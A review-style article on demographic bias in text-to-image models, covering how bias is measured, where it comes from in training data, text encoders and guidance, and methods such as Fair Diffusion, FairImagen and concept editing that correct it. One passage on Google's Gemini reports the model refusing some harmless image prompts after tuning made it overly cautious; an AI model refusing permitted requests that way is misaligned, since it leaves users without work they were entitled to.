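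Fairness and safety are only weakly correlated across the 15 models. The correlation between average skew and the share of safe images is −0.34, so the more balanced models were slightly safer, but with so few models that could easily be chance. Without SDXL and Vila-u, the correlation is only −0.12. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, is among the most balanced models, yet nearly half of its images on these prompts were unsafe. HunyuanDiT is just as unsafe and far more skewed.

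This comparison can't show how a single model changes when a developer makes it safer. Li and colleagues applied four safety methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, including Safe Latent Diffusion and Erased Stable Diffusion. The share of safe images rose from 53 percent to between 64 and 80 percent, but they didn't report how the methods affected fairness.

The two benchmarks sometimes give different results for the same model. HoloFair's gender score for Show-o corresponds to a split of about 59 to 41, and T2ISafety's to about 85 to 15. The benchmarks use different prompts and classifiers, so a single score shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of a model.

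### How wrong are the classifiers?

A classifier can judge only a person's appearance, and generated people have no gender identity or ancestry to check its labels against. Most audits also use only two genders, and only 6 of the 36 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed used more than two. Racial categories are rough as well. HoloFair combines Middle Eastern and Latino people into "Others" because annotators and classifiers often disagreed about them, so it can't detect whether a model leaves out one of these groups.

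Even within these categories, classifiers make more mistakes on some groups than others. Balestri cites the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, in which commercial gender classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified over 30 percent of darker-skinned women. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that its attractiveness classifier was wrong on 23 percent of female faces and 9 percent of male faces.

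Such errors change the measured shares in a predictable way. If a share $p$ of the images show women, and the classifier is right about women with probability $a_w$ and about men with probability $a_m$, it will on average report a share of

$$q=p\,a_w+(1-p)(1-a_m).$$

Suppose that 20 percent of the images show women and the classifier is right about 95 percent of women and 90 percent of men. It will report 0.19 + 0.08 = 27 percent women, because it mistakes some of the many men for women. Errors therefore tend to make a strong skew look milder. An auditor who knows the two accuracies can solve the equation for $p$:

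$$p=\frac{q-(1-a_m)}{a_w-(1-a_m)}.$$

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested this correction on hand-labeled generated images. For one Stable Diffusion prompt, the true share of women was 18.6 percent. CLIP measured 20.3 percent, and the correction brought this down to 18.7. A weaker classifier, used on images from an older kind of face generator called StyleGAN2, correctly identified about 80 percent of women and 92 percent of men. It measured 53 percent women where the hand labels gave 64 percent, an error that would make a clear skew look like near balance.

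HoloFair's classifier is more accurate. On 518 generated images, it classified gender correctly 97.9 percent of the time, age 95.4 percent and race 92.3 percent. These errors can't explain SDXL's drop from 0.82 to 0.29. But the error rate on race, nearly 8 percent, is about as large as the share of minorities in Blip3-o's images, so that model's exact race score is uncertain.

The wording of the prompt can affect measured bias more than classifier errors do. Teo and colleagues counted by hand and found that 22.6 percent of the faces were women when they asked Stable Diffusion for the face of "one person", compared with 54.8 percent when they asked for "a person".

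### What should the images be compared with?

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared images from four Stable Diffusion models with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations, using five prompt phrasings per occupation, and DeepFace classified 76.4 percent of the people as men.

The choice of reference can change the direction of the measured bias, and therefore the correction a developer would make. In this test, 65 percent of the nurses that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated were women. That is 15 percentage points above an equal split but 22 points below the share of women among registered nurses in the US, which is 87 percent.

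The same thing happens with pilots. Women made up 12 to 20 percent of the pilots drawn by the three older models, far below half but above their 9 percent share of US pilots.

For other occupations, both references lead to the same conclusion. Women make up 74 percent of teachers in the US workforce figures but only 17 percent of those drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1. Averaged over the 20 occupations, the share of women in the four models' images was 20 to 31 percentage points below the workforce figures. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest model, had the smallest gap. SDXL had the largest, though the researchers ran it at half its intended width and height, which may have affected its result. On neutral prompts, by contrast, Stable Diffusion 1.5 looked nearly balanced in T2ISafety, as did SDXL in HoloFair.

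Researchers also have to choose which workforce figures to use. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown used 46 percent women, which averages the figures for janitors (about 29 percent) and for maids and housekeepers (89 percent). The figures also depend on the country, and Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, used German employment statistics instead. They also asked people to judge bias in the images and found that the standard measures only partly agreed with those judgments.

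A country's general population is a third possible reference. It gives nearly the same target as equal shares for gender, but the two targets can differ widely for race. With five racial groups, equal shares would make 20 percent of the people depicted white, well below the white share of the population in the United States and well above it in India.

The right reference depends on what the pictures are for, so measurement can't settle the choice. An illustration of today's nursing staff might reasonably match the workforce, while a recruitment campaign might aim for equal shares. Auditors should at least name their reference and say how large a gap they would accept. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, found that many papers name a reference but few state an acceptable gap. One audit they cite set a limit of 5 percentage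 points from US workforce figures, and only 8 of its 43 occupations met it.

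## Why does demographic bias persist?

Demographic bias in generated images can come from the training images and their captions, the pretrained text encoder, or the guidance used during sampling. The evidence is strongest for the training data because the first Stable Diffusion models were trained on public datasets that anyone can inspect. There is less evidence about text encoders, and most of the evidence on guidance is recent.

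### Who appears in the training images?

LAION-400M and LAION-5B are collections of about 400 million and 5 billion web images, each paired with the short text a website attached to it. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labeled almost all of the smaller collection. Their software found 200 million people who were large enough in the picture to classify. About 42 percent appeared to be men and 35 percent women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. About 28 percent were labeled white, roughly four times the share labeled Black, the next largest group. More than half got no racial label because nothing visible suggested one. The race figures are rough, since two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than they agreed with the classifier.

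LAION-5B has a similar mix. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) tried a million of its links, fewer than half of which yielded a usable image, and analyzed 79,902 faces. Their two classifiers differed widely on the share of men, which was 57 to 61 percent according to FairFace and above 70 percent according to DeepFace. Both found a White majority or close to it and a concentration of people aged 20 to 39, with women overrepresented among younger people and men among older ones. The multilingual part of LAION-5B was somewhat more racially diverse than the English part, but also more male.

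The words that appear with each group affect an image model more than this headcount does. Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words related to crime. Men's share of the matching images was 57 percent higher than their share of the whole dataset. Black people's share was 51 percent higher, Middle Eastern people's was about three times as high, and White people's was 22 percent lower. Excluding captions with a neutral tone, 33 percent of captions for men were negative, compared with 21 percent for women and 40 percent for Middle Eastern people.

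Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that an emotion classifier more often labeled men's faces as angry and women's as happy. This is weaker evidence, because the classifier was right only about two-thirds of the time on its own test set and may have learned the same stereotype.

### How closely do the pictures follow the data?

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether these patterns predict what a model generates. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they took the training images that showed only men or only women and calculated the share showing women. They then generated images of each category with two early versions of Stable Diffusion, aiming for 100 usable images per category, and compared the shares. A linear fit explained about 64 percent of the variation between categories. The figure was similar for versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M.

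The result shows that categories with more men in the training images also tend to have more men in the output. The paper summarizes this as 60 to 70 percent of gender bias being predictable from the data, but that figure isn't the share of the skew that the data caused. If a model doubled every category's distance from an even split, the line would fit perfectly even though the model had exaggerated the skew in the data. The same test for race was inconclusive because too few captions paired these categories with people who weren't White.

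### Does the model exaggerate its training data?

Bias amplification occurs when a model's output is more skewed than its training data. The training objective does not obviously explain this, since it rewards reproducing the proportions in that data.

An early audit found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 amplified the gender skew in its training data for many occupations. *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023), which also introduces a correction method called Fair Diffusion, compared 1.83 million LAION-5B images of people in about 150 occupations with images generated by the model. The skew was stronger in the generated images for 56 percent of the occupations, about the same for 22 percent and weaker for 22 percent. Teachers, for example, were nearly balanced in the training data but not in the output, while designers were less skewed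 in the output. The study used CLIP to find the training images, so CLIP's own associations may have affected which ones were counted.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, suspected that comparing training images with generated ones overstates how much the model amplifies bias. Captions often state a person's gender, while test prompts deliberately leave it out. People also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68 percent of the images of female mechanics had a caption that stated the gender, compared with 30 percent of those of male mechanics. Images whose captions say only "mechanic" therefore show a larger share of men than images of mechanics overall, and the test prompts resemble those captions.

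They measured amplification for each occupation as

$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|,$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ is the percentage in the training images. For engineers, 25 percent of the training images showed women but only 10 percent of the generated ones did, so the amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. Among training images whose captions didn't state gender, only 10 percent showed women. Compared with those, the amplification was zero.

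The table shows the average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 62 occupations and four prompt phrasings, with 500 images for each combination.

| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |

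Seshadri and colleagues also used the training captions themselves as prompts, and the average fell to 0.68 points. This figure makes the model look better than it is, because more than half of the captions state a gender and the model generated the stated gender 98 percent of the time. For captions that don't state one, the average was 2.05 points.

The two restrictions together account for about two-thirds of the original gap. The remaining gap depends on the prompt's phrasing. It was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" a person in the occupation and 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of" one. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't work out how much CLIP contributed, because OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's training data.

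The correction explains most of the gap, but it doesn't change what users get. A user who types "engineer" still gets 10 percent women, although women make up 25 percent of the engineers in the model's training pictures. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the training captions to resemble the prompts people use. Many newer models already train on long AI-written captions, which may state gender more or less often than web captions do, so those models' results can't be inferred from these figures.

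Later work doesn't rule out some real amplification. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the bias that their linear fit doesn't predict to indirect associations in the data, nonlinear effects of training, or amplification by the model. Friedrich and colleagues had already named CLIP, the training data, and the training objective as possible sources of the shift between data and output.

### Association tests on CLIP

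Association tests measure whether an encoder places a concept closer to one group than to another. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, describe the best-known version, which compares average cosine similarities:

$$s(w)=\text{average of }\cos(w,a)\;-\;\text{average of }\cos(w,b).$$

Here $w$ is the embedding of a word such as "nurse", $a$ runs over embeddings of words for men, and $b$ runs over embeddings of words for women. In one older set of word embeddings, "nurse" has a similarity of 0.255 with "man" and 0.441 with "woman", so its score is −0.186. "Philosopher" scores 0.290 − 0.176 = 0.114. The full test compares groups of words, such as technical and caring professions.

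Friedrich and colleagues ran a picture version of this test on CLIP. Pictures of men were closer to pictures of science and pictures of women closer to pictures of the arts, with an effect size of 0.63 standard deviations. The effect was 0.57 for engineering versus caregiving and 0.58 for career versus family. When the test compared White men with Black women, the three effects rose to 1.48, 1.57 and 0.99, though the last wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard. This is only indirect evidence about Stable Diffusion, because the test used CLIP's image encoder, not its text encoder.

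Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, tested the text encoder directly. They compared the embedding of each occupation with the embeddings of the same word preceded by "male" and "female". These are some of their results:

| Occupation | Similarity with "male" version | Similarity with "female" version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.971 | 0.919 | 0.052 |
| Architect | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.033 |
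| Doctor | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.015 |
| Hairdresser | 0.951 | 0.958 | −0.007 |
| Nurse | 0.951 | 0.973 | −0.022 |

The differences in the embeddings follow stereotypes, but skewed embeddings don't guarantee skewed pictures. Lee and colleagues note that in many studies of language models, bias in embeddings didn't always carry over to the tasks that use them. Kuchlous and colleagues found only a mild correlation between skew in the embeddings and skew in the pictures Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated for 146 professions.

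In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) traced gender bias through the model using sets of three prompts that differed only in the word "person", "woman" or "man". They generated all three images in each set from the same starting noise. The "person" version was closer to the "man" version than to the "woman" version in the text embeddings, final latents and images.

Their figures also suggest that the encoder isn't the only cause. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the text embedding for "person" had a similarity of 0.931 with "man" and 0.909 with "woman", a gap of 0.022. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, which uses a different text encoder, the gap was only 0.002. Yet the gap in the finished latents fell only from 0.028 to 0.023. The newer encoder places all three prompts closer together, so the drop in the embedding gap overstates the improvement, but if the latent gap depended mainly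 on the encoder, it should have shrunk more.

### Why a frozen encoder can pass on its bias

Suppose a developer assembles training images in which half of the nurses are men, but uses a frozen text encoder that places "nurse" very close to "female nurse". The denoiser receives each prompt only as vectors from the encoder, so it has to produce a balanced mix for one prompt and only women for the other from nearly identical inputs. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the model can still produce more women than men for "nurse".

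Kuchlous and colleagues put this in mathematical form. Assume that the denoiser's estimate changes by at most $L$ times the change in the embedding. Then

$$\text{TV}\le L\sqrt{T}\,\lVert e(\text{nurse})-e(\text{female nurse})\rVert,$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $T$ is the length of the denoising process and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest possible difference between the two prompts in the probability of any outcome. If the right-hand side is 0.1 and "female nurse" always produces women, then "nurse" must produce women at least 90 percent of the time.

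According to the paper, this guarantee applies only if the embeddings are extremely close. $L$ also isn't fixed, because training can make the denoiser more sensitive to small differences. With enough balanced pictures of nurses, the loss rewards the denoiser for telling the two prompts apart. An encoder's associations should therefore matter most for occupations that are rare in the training data, though this experiment didn't test that.

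To separate the encoder's effect from that of the data, Kuchlous and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and people with no stated occupation, with each group split evenly between men and women. They used the older word embeddings from the example above, in which "nurse" is closer to "woman" and "philosopher" is closer to "man". The trained model drew women in 59.6 percent of its pictures of nurses, 44.6 percent of its pictures of philosophers and 50.4 percent of its pictures of people with no stated occupation.

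This supports the idea that an encoder can introduce a skew that isn't in the images, but the evidence is limited. After the researchers discarded unclear pictures, 109 nurses and 130 philosophers remained. The philosopher result alone could easily be chance, but the 15-point difference between the two occupations probably isn't. The model was also tiny, producing 64-by-64-pixel pictures, and it didn't use CLIP.

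### Changing the encoder

Another test is to alter the text encoder in a finished model and count who appears in its images. *LightFair* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder until an occupation's embedding is equally far from the average picture of a man and the average picture of a woman in that occupation. The original encoder guides the first quarter of sampling and the altered one guides the rest. On a scale where 0 means each group appears equally often, the gender bias of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.30 and its racial bias from 0.54 to 0.18.

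This result, like the one Shen and colleagues got with the same component, shows that the encoder is a good place to correct a skew, but not that the skew started there. If the denoiser has learned to draw mostly male executives, an encoder that leans towards "female executive" can compensate. *LightFair* goes further and concludes that the encoder introduces bias and the denoiser amplifies it. But it bases this on comparing similarities between texts with similarities between images for only six occupations, and the two aren't necessarily on the same scale.

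A cleaner test would be to train otherwise identical models with different encoders and measure the demographics of the people in their images. *No Safe Dose* trained such models but compared how often they generated unsafe images.

Replacing CLIP hasn't eliminated demographic bias. FLUX.2 uses a large language model as its text encoder instead, and its images are still strongly skewed. This doesn't rule out text encoders as a source of the bias, because large language models also learn from web text.

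### How guidance sharpens a skew

Guidance pushes an image away from what the model would generate from an empty prompt, so if a prompt makes men more likely to appear, stronger guidance makes them even more likely to appear.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Assume that, within each gender, all the pictures fit the prompt equally well. Let $o_c$ be the ratio of men to women for the prompt without extra guidance, and $o_\varnothing$ the ratio for the empty prompt. At guidance strength $w$, the ratio becomes

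$$o_w=o_\varnothing\left(\frac{o_c}{o_\varnothing}\right)^w.$$

If 80 percent of dentists are men at strength 1 and the empty prompt is balanced, the ratio is 4 to 1. At strength 2 it is 16 to 1, or 94 percent men. The result also depends on the empty prompt:

| Mix at strength 1 | Mix for the empty prompt | Mix at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent men | 50 percent women | 94 percent men |
| 80 percent men | 60 percent women | 96 percent men |
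| 80 percent women | 60 percent women | 91 percent women |
| 60 percent women | 60 percent women | 60 percent women |

When the empty prompt produces more women than men, guidance exaggerates male majorities more than female ones. Real models shift much less than this formula predicts, partly because images of the same gender don't all fit a prompt equally well.

In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how guidance strength affects bias in three models. They divided the total bias into the part present at a reference strength and the part that appears when the strength changes. For each of 33 occupations, they generated images at five strengths and counted the women.

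In FLUX.2, the share of women in an average occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points between guidance strengths 1 and 5. At the guidance strength that skewed each occupation most, the share was on average 44.3 points from an even split, close to the 50 points that would mean only one gender appeared. This average was 43.0 points for Stable Diffusion 3 and 32.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, though the three models were tested over different ranges of guidance.

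Stronger guidance also exaggerated male majorities more often than female ones. Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations and four phrasings, using US workforce figures to decide which gender was the majority in each occupation. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority's share in 96.2 percent of cases for mostly male occupations, but only 39.6 percent for mostly female ones. In Stable Diffusion 3, the difference was small, at 75.0 percent against 70.8 percent.

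As in the last row of the table above, guidance left one mix unchanged. This mix was about 61 percent women in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63 percent in FLUX.2, from which Kim and colleagues infer that the empty prompt leans female in both models. When they shifted the empty prompt's embedding towards "male", the mix that guidance leaves unchanged moved to 52 and 50 percent women, and the lopsidedness shrank. This result makes their explanation more convincing than the correlation alone would.

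Their correction, StayFair, uses the same adjustment. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and chooses a shifted empty prompt for each request to keep group shares as steady as possible when guidance changes. In FLUX.2, the variation fell from 15.9 to 8.4 points and the worst-case distance from an even split fell from 44.3 to 36.0, with similar image quality. For race in Stable Diffusion 3, the variation fell only from 20.2 to 16.0 points. StayFair mostly keeps guidance from worsening a skew, but the skew already in the model remains.

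These findings matter to the amplification dispute because an uncorrected model should roughly follow its training data at strength 1. If its output shifts towards the majority above that strength, the model is amplifying the bias in its data, and differences between captions and prompts can't explain the shift. Kim and colleagues found that most of the shift occurs at low strengths, so a study that uses only one ordinary setting can't separate it from the model's other biases.

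Guidance can also undo part of a correction. Kim and colleagues used Shen and colleagues' method to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 for balance at a guidance strength of 7.5. When they then varied the strength from 2.5 to 12.5, the share of women in an average occupation still varied by 19.3 points. StayFair reduced this variation to 9.4 points, which was less than they got by fine-tuning the model at several strengths.

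## Can bias be corrected by prompts or edits?

Without retraining a model, developers can change who appears in its pictures by rewriting the prompt, steering the embeddings or the sampling, or recalculating some of the weights with a formula. All of these methods can correct bias in the pictures generated from a prompt like "a portrait of a dentist". They work less well when the prompt states a group or implies one through history or fact.

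### Adding words to the prompt

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt in July 2022. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique to make images reflect the diversity of the world's population when a prompt describes a person, such as "firefighter", without specifying race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique. That number is hard to interpret without the baseline rate, because it could mean a rise from 1 to 12 percent or from 8 to 96 percent.

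The announcement didn't explain the technique, but users inferred that the service was adding words such as "Black" and "female" to their prompts. NBC News' *No quick fix* reports that Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, found that the updated model followed his prompts less accurately. Other testers had the same problem and suspected that the diversity technique was the cause.

With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT openly rewrote users' prompts. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), people in images from an early trial were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's instructions to describe more varied people when a prompt didn't specify who they were. Early versions overcorrected, adding people to scenes that had none and giving human traits to nonhuman things. Describing one person could also change how another looked. In one concert scene, calling the guitarist Asian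 made the violinist look Asian too.

OpenAI used an internal test to score how well several set-ups rewrote prompts the way it wanted. The untuned instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Having another language model rewrite the prompts a second time raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions alone, citing speed and user experience among its reasons.

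The launched version of DALL·E 3 still seems to have skewed heavily toward men and white people. In March 2025, OpenAI compared it with its successor, 4o image generation (which isn't a diffusion model), on prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". For prompts about one person, DALL·E 3 produced men 86 percent of the time and white people 90 percent of the time. The successor's figures were 79 and 67 percent.

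Microsoft's *Understanding social biases through the text-to-image generation lens* found that adding descriptors like "female" to prompts often reduced the variety and quality of the images.

### The Gemini episode

In February 2024, Google paused the Gemini app's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Users had been sharing historically inaccurate pictures, including some of people of color in German uniforms from the Second World War.

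In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but had failed to account for prompts "that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan added that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely. Someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", Raghavan wrote, should get exactly that.

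Raghavan doesn't say in his account whether the tuning involved rewriting prompts. But a prompt rewriter would make the same mistake if it checked only whether the prompt mentions a race. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention one, although the date and the army make some races far more likely than others. The rule OpenAI announced in 2022 has the same flaw.

OpenAI's 2025 evaluation tested historical accuracy with prompts such as "the founding fathers" and measured how often the people in the pictures had the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92 percent and 4o image generation scored 97 percent. OpenAI expects the model to comply if a user explicitly asks for something historically inaccurate.

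Google brought back images of people later in 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users. Google's *New in Gemini* cites technical improvements, better evaluation sets, adversarial testing and "clear product principles".

Companies have said less about the subject recently. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* mentions that specialized teams evaluated "representation". OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its card for version 2.5 have no results on demographic bias. In Balestri's audit, about 96 percent of the people generated by a Google model and an OpenAI model looked white, which suggests that any correction then in place did little for prompts like "a person".

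### Fair Diffusion

Fair Diffusion, the correction method that Friedrich and colleagues proposed in 2023, leaves the prompt alone and adds a term to the guidance formula:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+w\,[\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing]+\gamma.$$

The first part is ordinary guidance. Leaving out some refinements, the new term for gender is

$$\gamma=\pm\,s\,[\epsilon_f-\epsilon_m],$$

where $\epsilon_f$ and $\epsilon_m$ are the denoiser's noise estimates for "female person" and "male person", and $s$ is the strength. For each image, the software picks plus or minus at random. In the earlier guidance example, one entry came out at 1.7. If $\epsilon_f$ is 0.6, $\epsilon_m$ is 0.4 and $s$ is 2, the entry becomes 2.1 when the software steers towards a woman and 1.3 when it steers towards a man.

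The software uses a lookup table to identify which prompts need the correction. An operator who wants 70 percent women can have it steer towards women 70 percent of the time. The results match the chosen odds only if the steering works. If steering towards women succeeds nine times in ten and steering towards men always succeeds, even odds produce 45 percent women.

Friedrich and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with more than 150 occupations and 250 images of each. They counted an occupation as fair if 46 to 54 percent of its images showed women. The medians for mostly male and mostly female occupations both moved into that range, though some occupations stayed outside it. The method failed on "dishwasher" because the model often drew the machine. The edits preserved most of each picture's composition, which rewriting a prompt often changes.

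The method can only steer towards things the model can already draw from a description. Instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results. The two extra noise estimates also roughly double the denoiser's work at each step.

### Removing a direction from the embedding

Another approach is to delete the part of a prompt's embedding that carries gender. Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, trace this idea to a 2016 paper on word embeddings. The developer first finds a direction $b$, for example by subtracting the embedding of "she" from that of "he" and scaling the result to length 1. The corrected embedding is

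$$e'=e-(e\cdot b)\,b,$$

where $e\cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This is called a projection. Suppose $b$ is (0.6, 0.8) and "dentist" has the embedding (2, 1). Then $e\cdot b$ = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and $e'$ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new vector is at a right angle to $b$, so it no longer leans either way.

Now suppose "female dentist" has the embedding (0.2, −1.4). Its $e\cdot b$ is −1, and the projection again gives (0.8, −0.6). The correction has removed the gender the user asked for along with the stereotype. Real embeddings have many more entries, so some of the user's instruction would probably remain, but a plain projection can't distinguish a stated gender from an assumed one.

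A neutral embedding also doesn't guarantee balanced pictures, because the denoiser has associations of its own. Sambandham and Schön applied DebiasVL, a projection method from 2023, to FLUX.1. The normalized entropy for the gender of nurses was 0.00 both before and after the correction, so the nurses were still all of one gender.

### FairImagen

Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, use a more careful projection. They encode a small set of prompts that name groups, such as "an Asian man holding a phone", and look for a set of directions $P$ that solves

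$$\min_{P^\top P=I}\;-\operatorname{Tr}(P^\top\Sigma P)+\lambda\,\lVert BP\rVert^2.$$

$\Sigma$ describes how the embeddings vary, and $B$ contains the typical embedding of each group. The first term favors directions that keep more of the variation, because it carries the prompts' meaning. The second penalizes directions that keep differences between the groups, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The software then projects each new prompt's embedding onto the chosen directions.

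Removing a group's direction from the prompt embedding tended, on its own, to produce people who looked in between groups, such as men with feminine features. FairImagen therefore adds a random amount of that direction back. To correct gender and race together, it treats each combination, such as Black women, as a separate group.

Fu and colleagues tested the method with Stable Diffusion 3 on 100 professions, making 12 images of each. These are the results for correcting gender and race together. A fairness score of 1 means the groups appear in equal shares, and 0 means only one group appears.

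| Method | Gender fairness | Race fairness | Match to prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| Prompt asks the model to avoid bias | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.764 | 0.591 |
| Prompt names a group, in rotation | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.747 | 0.574 |
| TBIE, an earlier projection method | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.776 | 0.546 |
| FairImagen | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.753 | 0.544 |

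A gender score of 0.16 corresponds to a split of about 92 to 8, and 0.54 to about 73 to 27. FairImagen's result is somewhat better than it looks, because with only 12 images per profession, even a model that chose each person's gender by tossing a coin would average about 0.77.

On race, however, FairImagen barely beat a prompt with an instruction to avoid bias. Its advantage over earlier embedding methods also depends on the task. When correcting only gender, FairImagen averaged 0.624 across fairness, prompt match and quality, against 0.623 for a method that swaps gendered words. Its lead was clearer when it corrected both gender and race.

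Naming a group in each prompt gave by far the best fairness scores, with no loss of measured quality. Fu and colleagues treat this as an upper bound rather than a practical alternative, because someone has to write a separate prompt for every image. That objection is weak for a service that already uses a language model to rewrite every request. In 2024, Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* found that DALL·E 3 expanded even "generate a banana" into a detailed description.

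The prompts that named groups did worse than FairImagen on historical subjects. For subjects such as "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France", they produced some images of women, while FairImagen still produced mostly men. Fu and colleagues consider this a strength of FairImagen because it preserves what they see as a justified association. But nothing in the projection distinguishes justified associations from unjustified ones. It may leave any very strong association in place, including some stereotypes.

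### Embedding Arithmetic

Sambandham and Schön add a direction instead of removing one. To find the direction for "female", they take ten professions, subtract the embedding of each plain prompt from that of the same prompt with "female" added, and average the differences. For each image, the software draws a group at random and computes

$$e'=e+\alpha\,v,$$

where $v$ is the group's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. The method changes only the single CLIP embedding that summarizes the whole prompt. It doesn't touch the embeddings from T5, the model's other text encoder.

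The test used four professions that hadn't contributed to the directions, with 100 images of each. The table shows the results for FLUX.1 with directions that combine gender and race. The gender and race columns give normalized entropy, where 1 is an even mix. Coherence is how confidently three vision-language models agreed that an image showed the profession.

| Profession | Gender, before and after | Race, before and after | Coherence, before and after |
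|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.50, 0.99 | 0.17, 0.82 | 0.58, 0.61 |
| Mechanic | 0.08, 0.99 | 0.08, 0.93 | 0.64, 0.60 |
| Flight attendant | 0.41, 0.99 | 0.18, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.62 |
| Nurse | 0.00, 0.68 | 0.21, 0.80 | 0.57, 0.57 |

These are large gains with little downside, although the score for nurses still corresponds to a gender split of about 82 to 18. A direction for gender alone raised the gender entropy for nurses further, to 0.95, but left the race entropy at 0.23. A combined direction probably contains less of the "male" component at the same strength. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the gender entropy for flight attendants reached only 0.53 with the combined directions.

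No single strength suits every profession. Pictures of carpenters changed from men to women at a strength of about 0.75, but pictures of nurses changed from women to men only at about 1.5. Above 3, the pictures no longer matched the profession. The main tests used 1.25 throughout.

The method is also a poor fit for groups of people. Because it changes the embedding of the whole prompt, it could push every member of "a team of doctors" towards the same gender and race.

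### Unified Concept Editing

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2024) introduced Unified Concept Editing, which changes the model's weights without conventional training. It works on the matrices inside the denoiser that transform the text embeddings before they influence the picture. For each such matrix, the developer makes one list of concepts to edit, $E$, and another of concepts to preserve, $P$, and finds the new matrix $W$ that minimizes

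$$\sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_{\text{old}}\,c_j\rVert^2.$$

Here $c$ is a concept's text embedding, $v_i$ is the desired new output for an edited concept, and $W_{\text{old}}$ is the original matrix. The first sum measures how far the edited concepts are from their targets, and the second measures how much the preserved concepts have changed.

An exact solution exists because every term is the square of something linear in $W$. The sum therefore has the shape of a bowl, and its lowest point is where the derivative is zero. Solving for that point gives

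$$W=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}v_ic_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}W_{\text{old}}\,c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{k\in E\cup P}c_kc_k^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings together cover every direction. Adding a small penalty for any change to $W$ guarantees that it exists.

In this small example, the embeddings have two entries and the output is one number. The original matrix is (2, 3). The developer wants to lower the output for "doctor" from 2 to 1 and keep the output for "professor" at 5. The formula gives the new matrix (1, 4).

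| Concept | Embedding | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor (edited) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Professor (preserved) | (1, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Surgeon (not listed) | (0.9, 0.1) | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Tree (not listed) | (0, 1) | 3 | 4 |

Editing how a model depicts "doctor" also changes how it depicts "surgeon", because the two words have similar embeddings. That side effect is welcome, but the edit also changes unrelated concepts such as "tree", so the developer needs a long list of concepts to preserve.

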